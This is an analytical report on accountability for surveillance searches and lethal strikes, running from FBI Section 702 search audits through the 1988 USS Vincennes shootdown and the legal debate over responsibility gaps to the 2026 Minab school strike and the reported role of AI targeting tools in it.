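The FBI's main search system had a filter that listed the people in contact with a foreign target. A user could select one of them and read only that person's communications with the target. For example, if a search for a foreign hacker returned messages with 40 people, the user could select an engineer in Ohio and see only the engineer's messages. The system did not treat this as a new search, so the user did not have to give a reason or get approval, and the system did not log the selection.

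The division's lawyers have occasionally found such problems by watching FBI staff use the system during office visits and training. They learned of the filter in about August 2024 and later concluded that using it counted as a search. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed it so that the system logged each use, and switched it back on later that year.

Nobody can now work out how often people used the filter or whether they had good reasons. The division thought most uses would probably have met the legal standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, takes a similarly mild view. But an agent can narrow a proper search for a foreigner until it becomes a search for one American, and the written reason exists to justify that step. The 98.6% compliance rate therefore covers only the logged searches and excludes an unknown number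 that had no entry to audit.

The problem was probably wider than one filter. A March 2026 ruling by the court is still secret, but according to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, the court found that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter and that the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report that the court ordered the agencies to redesign the filters to follow the search rules. If these accounts are right, the 2025 total is incomplete too.

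Under its own published policy, the government should have reviewed the ruling for release within 180 days, by 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the administration in October to demand an explanation, according to *Senators* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has sued to obtain the ruling.

### What caused the improvement

The FBI made so many changes in a few years that the inspector general did not try to measure the effect of each one. The order of the changes still rules out some explanations.

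Although FBI staff had been giving reasons for their searches since 2019, 9.4% of the searches reviewed in 2021 failed the legal standard. In September 2021 the court questioned whether choosing a reason from a list amounted to a written statement of facts. The FBI then required users to explain each search in their own words before viewing the results. Some users found ways around this, so in 2023 the FBI closed the gaps by requiring the reason before the search could run.

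Lawyers' approval of every search cannot explain the early improvement either, because it began in April 2024 and the failure rate had already fallen to 3.1% in 2022. It may have helped bring the rate below 1%. The evidence for approval of batches is stronger. A batch runs many search terms at once under one reason, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. Auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021, but only two that failed the legal standard after lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023.

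A change to the default setting in mid-2021 probably did most to reduce the number of searches. Until then, the system searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user excluded it, and some employees did not realise they were searching it. In 2022 the court wrote that the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for a steep fall in searches. The change must also have lowered the error rate, because accidental searches seldom have a proper justification. The better written reasons arrived only a few months later, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

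The FBI seems to have made nearly all of these changes because of outside review. The division found the violations, the court objected to them, and the FBI usually acted after pressure from one or both. Written reasons helped the auditors because users who had not recorded a reason, as with searches for foreigners, sometimes could not remember it when an auditor asked weeks or months later. Having to write a reason may also have made users think before searching, as the inspector general believes, but the evidence for that is weaker.

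### Are there really fewer searches?

The fall since 2021 is very probably real. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched Section 702 data in the year from April 2024. Each of them would have had to use the unlogged filter on Americans roughly 1,200 to 2,000 times that year to account for the difference between the 2021 and 2024 totals. The difference between 2022 and 2024 would have required only 46 to 76 uses each, or about one a week, which is quite possible. This second comparison is uncertain, because people may have been using the filter in 2022 as well.

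Part of the fall may be due to agents skipping searches they should have made. FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that they were very concerned about missing threats. Witnesses attributed agents' reluctance to search to the paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors and fear of punishment, which some staff called "FISA jail". None of the users interviewed said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has properly studied the causes.

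Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in only six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. But some people waited months for a decision, and the FBI could suspend their access to the data in the meantime, even if they had made an honest mistake.

Written reasons can also reassure the people who write them. One medium-sized FBI office has required a reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search since June 2023, including searches about foreigners. Its lawyers did not find the work unreasonable, and agents valued having a record that would protect them later.

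### Weaker auditing and an expired law

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing lost its independent standing in 2025. Attorney General William Barr had authorised it in 2020, with an assistant director in charge. In March its staff learned it would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division, and its head resigned the next month. Staff said their duties had not changed, but the unit that audited searches had only three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies, and the contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026.

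The inspector general therefore recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every search for an American after their legal duty to do so expired in April 2026. The FBI replied that it would continue to work with them on these reviews.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after the House failed to extend it, partly for a reason that had little to do with searches. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily. Collection has continued because the court approved it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027, and orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules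 and the court's oversight still apply to those orders.

In November, leading members of both parties wanted to restore the law before the new Congress took office. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not decided by 18 November whether to include it in the annual defence bill. It is unconfirmed whether the final text does.

The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a judge's approval to search the data for information about Americans. A federal district court ruled in February 2025 that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, and the case is on appeal. Just Security argues that warrants would remove agents' fear of punishment, because the only penalty for a weak application would be a refusal. Requiring warrants is also more practical than it was in 2021 because there are fewer searches. The government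 mainly objects that delays could lead to deaths, and supporters of a warrant requirement usually propose exceptions for emergencies.

### Lessons for dispatch decisions

The FBI's experience suggests that operators should not choose their reasons from a list. When time is short, a spoken reason would give a reviewer more to check than one picked from a list. For planned strikes and arrests, the software should block the order until the officer has entered a specific reason. Reviewers would still have to test whether that reason was the real one. The FBI's auditors mostly check whether the stated facts justify the search, and an agent with a private motive could supply facts that do.

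That risk grows if software helps to write the reasons. The FBI's audit office built a training tool that scores proposed searches for legal risk, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help users word their justifications. A tool that did this in a targeting cell could make weak decisions look well supported, so reviewers would need to know which words the officer wrote.

A military could copy the default setting and the batch rule fairly easily. Automatic firing should be off by default. An officer who approves 80 targets under one description should need a second person to agree, because a single mistake could affect all 80. Auditors should also sit beside operators and list every button or menu that can start, redirect or widen an attack. An operator who redirects a drone in flight from one lorry to another has made a new dispatch decision, even if the software records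 it as a change of course.

A military should record refusals as well as approvals. The FBI records the deputy director's approvals of sensitive searches but not the requests he turns down. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had declined several, but the FBI could not provide any data on them. The inspector general recommended keeping a record and suggested a spreadsheet would do. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general disagreed, partly because a record would help ensure that the FBI applies its standards consistently.

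The FBI's timetable would be too slow for most uses of force. Approval of sensitive searches sometimes took weeks or months, and the law gave auditors up to 180 days to review each search. Auditing every search worked partly because there were so few of them. The auditors reviewed 9,089 in a year, a number that strikes would reach in about nine days at the pace of the first day of the 2026 war with Iran.

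An error rate that is acceptable for searches could also be disastrous for strikes. If a force carried out 1,000 strikes a day and 0.7% failed a similar standard, seven would fail every day. More than half of the FBI's failures were spelling mistakes, which might bring up a stranger's emails or nothing at all. A wrong digit in a set of coordinates can make a shell hit a neighbouring house. The FBI can retrain an employee after a faulty search, but a force has to catch such errors before it fires.

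A military might not face the same pressure to improve, either. The FBI's strictest rules protect Americans, who can vote and sue. Staff generally do not have to write a reason when they search for a foreigner. Most people whom American forces kill abroad are also foreigners, and no court has to approve the military's targeting rules each year. A court does have to approve the FBI's rules, but the public still cannot read the ruling that reportedly found agencies searching outside them.

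## Reconstructing a decision after harm and assigning responsibility

Auditors reviewing FBI searches check whether each one met a written standard. After a death, investigators also have to establish what happened, why, and whether anyone should be held responsible. Good records may settle the first of these questions but not the other two.

The shooting down of an Iranian airliner by USS Vincennes is an unusually well-documented example. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter and got no answer to their radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his report appears with his superiors' comments in the US Department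 of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

A sound reconstruction follows a fixed order. Investigators secure and copy the record, verify it, build a timeline, replay the software, compare the results with outside sources, interview the people involved, make findings, correct faults and publish.

### Securing and verifying the record

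Someone outside the unit should stop all deletion and copy everything that bears on the decision, including the radio recordings, video, saved screens and maintenance notes, which are easy to miss when copying the official log. A system that stays in service also overwrites its memory, so investigators need a copy of the software and its settings before anyone updates them.

A courier took the Vincennes's data tapes off the ship on 5 July. A Navy laboratory in Virginia signed for them the next day and copied everything except a small part of one tape, which it considered non-critical. Investigators could reconstruct which buttons many of the console operators had pressed. But nobody could extract data from the part of Aegis that ran the command displays, so investigators could not reconstruct what the captain, the tactical action officer or the senior air-defence officer had done at their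 own consoles.

Reviewers have to check the sensors as well as the log files, because an unaltered record of a faulty radar's readings is still wrong. This was a fair concern in 1988, since the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that sailors had repaired a fault in the ship's Aegis system on 6 June. But the ship had two separate measurements of the airliner's altitude. Its radar showed a maximum of 13,500 feet, and the aircraft's transponder, which answers radar signals with a code and a height, last reported 12,900 feet. The readings differ, but both rose steadily from takeoff, so a faulty sensor is an unlikely explanation for the reports of a descent.

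### Timeline and replay

A timeline lists every event by a single clock and gives the source for each. Fogarty's team underlined the events that came from the tapes and set the crew's recollections beside them. The two sources differed sharply in roughly the last minute before the missiles hit.

| What a crew member recalled | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|
| 7,700 feet when the aircraft was 15 miles away | 11,000 feet |
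| 7,800 feet at 10 miles | 12,950 feet |
| 6,000 to 7,000 feet when the ship fired | 12,950 feet |
| 445 knots, 7,800 feet and descending | 380 knots, about 12,000 feet and climbing |
| A military identity code | Only a civilian-type code |

An accurate timeline can still mislead if it starts too late. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* argues that the Fogarty inquiry dwelt on the last five minutes and ignored the actions that had left Captain Rogers so little time. Rogers had been heading for the gunboats at high speed for about half an hour. At 09:41 he received permission to fire on them, but according to his ship's data they did not turn towards him until 09:42. The inquiry's report left out the time of that turn. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, disclosed it to Congress four years later. Investigators should start the timeline early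 enough to include the decisions that created the time pressure.

The Navy partly reconstructed the shootdown on an Aegis mock-up in Virginia, which Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci visited. After seeing it, Crowe thought the displays should separate vital facts from the rest. The large screens that the senior officers relied on could not show altitude, so the officers had to read it from a small panel on a console.

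A replay can make the right answer look more obvious than it was at the time. Crowe and Carlucci knew which number mattered when they watched it, and they were not on a ship heeling over at 30 knots with its guns firing. A replay is good evidence of what was on the screen, but weak evidence of what a tired officer should have noticed.

The data also provided a probable explanation for the F-14 label. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it took off, but his equipment kept reading identity codes from the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of following the airliner. It probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators could work this out because they knew how he had set his console.

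### Outside sources and interviews

Outside sources on a strike might include satellite images, residents' videos, hospital records and another unit's radar. Each has weaknesses. A satellite may have passed overhead two days before the strike, and someone may have posted an old video with a new date. Investigators also have to check that an apparently separate source is not based on the account of the unit that carried out the strike.

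The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, illustrates this last problem. Its crew heard from the Vincennes that the aircraft was an F-14, so their use of that label did not confirm it. But some of them also read a civilian code and a rising altitude from their own equipment, which supports the tapes. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, decided the aircraft was not a threat because it was slow, climbing and emitting no radar signals. He later told the Naval Institute's author that he had not challenged Rogers because he assumed the cruiser's crew knew something he did not.

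Iran held the wreckage, any flight recorder and the passenger list. Fogarty's team requested them through diplomats but finished its investigation without most of them. Investigators will often lack such evidence after a strike abroad, because the people who hold the best physical evidence may have good reason not to trust them.

Witnesses should give their accounts separately, before they see the data, and then explain any differences. Delay gives them time to influence one another. The interviews in the Gulf began three days after the shootdown, on ships whose crews lived and worked together.

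One supervisor on the Vincennes remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. Fogarty found that the airliner had passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit, so the supervisor had remembered a real reading from the wrong moment. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress had also caused "scenario fulfillment", in which operators fitted the data to the attack they expected. This is plausible, but the tapes can show only that the operators were wrong, not whether every account was honest, and the Naval Institute's study criticises Fogarty for offering no opinion on that.

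### Findings, corrections and publication

Findings should separate facts, causes and fault. Du and Chen, whose design for robot fleets links signed messages into a record, also propose a program that does this. For each participant, it reports what duty applied, whether the participant broke it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. It can therefore report that someone broke a duty but that the outcome would have been the same otherwise.

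Fogarty's superiors disagreed on this point, each guessing what Rogers would have done without the final report of a rapid descent. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter.

Even if Crowe was right, the false report might still have been a cause. Suppose that either the F-14 label or the reported descent would have been enough by itself to make Rogers fire. A test that removes one error at a time would not count either as a cause, because Rogers would still have fired. Du and Chen instead grade each cause at 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before this one made a difference. Here k is 1, so each error scores one half. These grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to one. The method also requires rerunning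 the system without the suspected cause, which is impossible when the decision was a captain's. Du and Chen offer it only as an input to human judgement.

Corrections should cover the equipment, the procedures and the record itself. Fogarty recommended letting the large screens show altitude, making the identity reader follow the selected track, and wording radio warnings so that pilots could tell which aircraft the ship meant. The record needed correcting because the Vincennes had reported that evening that its target was an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. The usual danger is that a force fixes the equipment, which embarrasses nobody, without addressing its commanders' decisions.

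Public accounts can mislead when officials speak before they have the data or withhold important facts. Within days of the shootdown, the Pentagon backed away from its claim that the airliner had been as much as five miles outside its corridor. The airliner came down inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, 3.37 nautical miles from the centre line. According to the Naval Institute's study, the public version of the inquiry also omitted the cruiser's entry into Iranian waters. A published report should state what kind of information officials have removed and who decided to remove it.

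### Who answered for flight 655

Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable, and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own ship's system.

Crist approved most of the report but sent a letter of censure to the officer who had advised Rogers on air defence. The officer had passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him, which showed it climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* names him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. The letter was mild and would not have gone on his record, but Crowe still recommended withdrawing it, and Carlucci agreed. The Navy gave Rogers the Legion of Merit, a high decoration, when he left the ship in May 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times'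 *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*.

By 9 July, the first results from the Navy's laboratory had left no real doubt that the airliner was climbing. Whether an officer should have checked the altitude was a question about standards, which more data would not have answered. The reviewers excused each person because he had trusted someone else. Rogers trusted Lustig, and Lustig trusted a petty officer, whose error Fogarty attributed to stress. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed to the engagement from Bahrain, had no live data of his own and so trusted Rogers. Each excuse is reasonable by itself, but together they left nobody responsible for the 290 deaths.

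The reviewers were also too close to the people involved. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, and Less, who had approved the firing, was also Crist's subordinate.

Rogers has a serious defence. He had less than four minutes to decide about an aircraft that was not answering, and an Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. His decision to fire is easier to defend than his pursuit of the gunboats, which the inquiry hardly questioned. The Navy could also have acted against him without proving a crime. In 2017, it dismissed the commander of the Seventh Fleet because it had lost confidence in him after two collisions killed 17 sailors.

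### What a reasonable commander would have decided

The law of armed conflict judges commanders on the information available to them at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on the charge of laying waste to part of northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet advance that never came, and the tribunal found that he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. Later judges put more weight on whether the attacker had taken care. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

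Much depends on what counts as "available" information. If it is only what people told Rogers, he had been told of a descending F-14, although one officer had also called out that the aircraft might be commercial. If it includes what a glance at a console would have shown, the correct altitude was available to both him and Lustig. Crowe took roughly the narrow view, arguing that nobody can double-check every report in a battle. Crist took the wider view of Lustig's duties.

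The most useful log entries are the saved screen, the age of each input, the items the approver opened and the time left to decide. The result of the strike can be a reason to start a review, but reviewers should not use it to judge the decision. Before a court admits a saved screen, it needs evidence that the copy matches what the display showed. US federal evidence rules allow a witness to explain how a system works and why its output is accurate. They also let a qualified person certify a digital copy, usually by comparing hashes.

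The court also needs to know what competent officers normally do. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, points out that Australia has published no standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation. It suggests that units write their own procedures. Under one such procedure, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. A judge could compare an officer's conduct with such a procedure, whereas without one the trial would depend on the opinions of expert witnesses.

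### Intent and recklessness

To convict someone of a war crime at the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must generally show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Judges there held in 2009 that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, does not meet this general standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal did accept recklessness for attacks on civilians. National law often adds lesser offences, such as negligent homicide or neglect of duty.

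No finding suggests that Rogers knew he was firing at an airliner. Fogarty concluded that Rogers and his main air-defence operators sincerely believed the aircraft was hostile, and that belief would defeat a charge of deliberately attacking civilians.

A log could prove knowledge if it showed that an officer opened a warning about a clinic, read it for a minute and approved the strike anyway. An earlier refusal displayed on the same screen would also be strong evidence of knowledge. A reason recorded before release that matches the inputs would be evidence against it.

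An unopened warning helps an officer against a charge of recklessness, because he may not have known about the risk, but hurts him against a charge of negligence, because he could have looked. If he had left 40 such warnings unopened, a prosecutor could argue that he deliberately avoided learning about the risk.

Here the court mainly needs proof of who made the log entry. A login shows whose account approved a strike, but operators on a busy shift may share an account. American prosecutors can usually introduce an accused person's own words, while a defendant who wants to rely on his logged reason has to fit it within an exception to the hearsay rule, for example by showing that he recorded it at the time as part of routine work. A court-martial will generally exclude a suspect's later explanation if investigators obtained it without first giving the warning that American military law requires.

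### What a superior knew or should have known

A superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime without having ordered it. The prosecution must show that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Additional Protocol I refers to information that should have enabled the superior to conclude that a breach was happening. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that such information only had to be available to the superior, who need not have read it.

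Justification logs increase a general's legal exposure. Suppose software sends headquarters a monthly list of strikes on targets with outdated database listings. After three such lists, a general could hardly claim not to have been warned. The relevant entries are the delivery record, any attached complaints, and whatever the general did next, such as suspending the system or asking for an inquiry. A prompt order to recheck the listings would be good evidence for the defence. The court would need proof that the list reached the general's office and that the general had the authority to act on it.

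Command responsibility is hard to apply when software makes the error, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A program cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest and reasonable mistake does not commit one either. If a classifier mislabels a clinic as a barracks and a careful operator relies on it, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent, even if the commander had ignored a dozen warnings about the classifier. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander directly, for recklessly keeping the classifier in use.

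### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think automation can cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control to deserve blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility did not cover them.

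Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought it unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned their customers of the machine's limits and cannot foresee its choices, or the commander, who does not control those choices. He also thought punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

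Critics reply that a human remains answerable for the decision to use the machine. In 2013 the military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued that people still decide how to program an autonomous weapon and when to launch it, and that commanders are accountable if they knew or should have known it would be used unlawfully. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can have enough control over a weapon they do not steer, much as they do over soldiers. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argued instead that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, not by whether someone is to blame for every death.

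The main disagreement is over how specific a person's control must be for them to be responsible. Matthias and Sparrow require control over the particular harmful act, while their critics mostly require only control over the decision to run a known risk. The critics' view is more convincing for software that recommends targets, provided someone has measured how often it errs. If a commander fields a classifier that mislabels one building in fifty, no one can predict which buildings it will mislabel, but the commander has accepted that it will mislabel some.

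In The Forge, an Australian defence journal, Nicholas Carroll (2026) describes how a responsibility gap could arise even when a person approves each strike. A hurried operator trusts a high confidence score from a model that developers trained on flawed data and a commander approved for use, so each of them has a partial excuse. The USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 followed much the same pattern, though the ship's systems did not use machine learning. This suggests that divided work and mutual trust cause much of the responsibility gap that people attribute to AI.

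Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it rather than the people inside. Early coverage of the Vincennes inquiry fits her account. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that overwrought sailors who had misread the radar data were responsible. The official outcome fits less well, since nobody punished the sailors and Crowe recommended better displays.

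### What a log does to blame

A log can close the part of the responsibility gap that comes from missing facts. If it records the model version, its measured error rate and the person who accepted that error rate, a supposedly unpredictable failure may turn out to be a risk that someone chose to take. A log cannot close the gap when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. A death caused by such a failure may be nobody's fault, but the state can still owe the family an explanation and compensation.

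Logs can shift blame towards junior personnel, because software records an operator's clicks far more easily than a general's reasoning. An investigator may learn that a lieutenant looked at an image for six seconds but find nothing about the meeting that set a quota of 300 targets a day. The Vincennes tapes had this bias, since they preserved the junior operators' console actions and not the captain's. A force can reduce it by separately logging the decisions behind each dispatch, such as lowering a confidence threshold, cutting the number of reviewers or switching on an automatic mode. Each entry should include the name of the person who approved the change and their reason.

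The third possibility is that the log protects everyone who followed procedure, as it often should. An operator who checked every linked warning and relied on a listing that someone else had left out of date does not deserve punishment. But if everyone complied and a clinic was still destroyed, investigators should also examine who wrote the procedure and who knew it was failing. Otherwise a complete set of correct entries could end the inquiry too early, as the chain of reasonable trust did in 1988.

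Which of these effects is strongest will depend on whose decisions the log covers. Most proposed designs record operators' decisions in detail and their superiors' hardly at all, so blame seems more likely to shift to operators than to their superiors unless a force deliberately corrects for this.

### Naming one commander in advance

The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would designate one accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, so that blame does not spread across many people or fall to subordinates. The bill would also require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", so the person held accountable is meant to have real power over the decision.

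This would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else. A general who knows the Secretary will name him if something goes wrong has a reason to ask about error rates and staffing beforehand. The bill would also counter the tendency Elish describes, because the Secretary would name a senior officer rather than the person at the console.

The bill makes the commander accountable under existing military and international law, which still requires proof of intent, recklessness, or knowledge of a subordinate's crime. A court could therefore acquit a general even if the record names him as the accountable officer. Naming an accountable commander would have more effect if it carried consequences that need no criminal conviction, such as a duty to explain the decision in public or dismissal for poor supervision.

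A similar rule might have named Less or even Crist, instead of Rogers, as the accountable officer in the Vincennes case. Crist also appointed the investigator and reviewed the findings, so any law of this kind should bar the designated commander from controlling the inquiry.

### States and manufacturers

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. It never officially acknowledged wrongdoing, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

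Suppliers are harder to hold liable, at least in American courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* explains that a 1988 Supreme Court ruling protects contractors from some claims over designs that the government selected. Relatives of the victims sued both the government and the companies that helped build Aegis. Reinhardt (1992), writing for a federal appeals court in *Koohi v. United States*, rejected both claims. He held that courts could hear such a case, but that Congress had kept the government's immunity for wartime combat. He also wrote that the manufacturers owed no duty of care to people against whom the military directed force. A log that traced an error to a particular model version might still help the government recover money from its supplier under their contract.

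Reinhardt added that the government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. It also did not matter where the cruiser had been or which side had started the fight. The families' case therefore ended without any court having to decide what the ship's tapes proved.

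## The Minab school strike: records that existed and a review that was withheld

A strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The US military has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so readers cannot check the reasoning as they can with the Navy's report on flight 655. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They said an American analyst had noted years earlier that the site had changed, and that within about a week of the strike the military had evidence that it was responsible.

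### The strike and the death toll

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (The New York Times) that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016. Satellite images also showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the school.

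The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, staff phoned parents to collect their children. Missiles then hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed with pupils still there. AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

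Sources disagree on the death toll. The local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on 168, which the UN human rights chief cited as a reported figure in OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 had died, and American senators later used roughly the same number, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026).

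The figures of 156 and 157 are the best supported, because one comes with a breakdown of the victims and the other with their names. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper of Central Command came closest on 19 May, when he testified that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump initially blamed Iran, and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." The physical evidence points strongly to the United States. Just Security notes that a video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the day of the strike, and that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks.

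### The analyst's note and the target database

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the American records. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its listing.

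A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The two accounts may come from the same source. The note's exact wording is also unpublished. If it said "new walls at naval site", it was a much weaker warning than if it said "now a primary school".

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. When journalists asked about these faults, the DIA did not address them directly and said instead that its analysts' work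 was thorough.

Accounts differ on how the building was listed. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA's "target coding" labelled it as a military target. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that it was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. A preserved copy of the listing as it stood on 28 February would show which description was used.

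The Pentagon's separate no-strike list, which covers protected sites such as schools and hospitals, might also have caught the error. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped updates to it.

The military had made a similar mistake before. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the air strike on it killed three people. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff had too much work.

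### Warnings that the data was old

Even without the analyst's note, commanders reportedly had alerts in their targeting software to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources described these alerts and said that senior commanders bypassed repeated warnings, which contributed directly to the strike. Two of the sources attributed the decision to "expediency". Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that the commanders did not want to delay the target lists. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this.

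Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Barnes and colleagues report that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with newer satellite images. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, experts said they did not know whether anyone had asked for old and new images to be compared.

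Analysts could have checked the school weeks before the attack because its location was fixed. If comparing a listing with a recent image took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 32 analysts. Doubtful sites would need longer, but the agencies involved had dozens or hundreds of analysts working with military commands. Commanders could argue that delay was dangerous because the opening strikes, one of which killed Iran's supreme leader, depended on surprise. But they could have left unverified sites off the first day's list without postponing the rest of the attack.

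### Maven's disputed part

No public evidence shows whether Maven recommended the school as a target. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished investigation found flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI. These accounts are compatible, because software could have correctly passed on an old listing to people who trusted it too much.

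Reports also differ about what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers identify points of interest. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide whether to strike.

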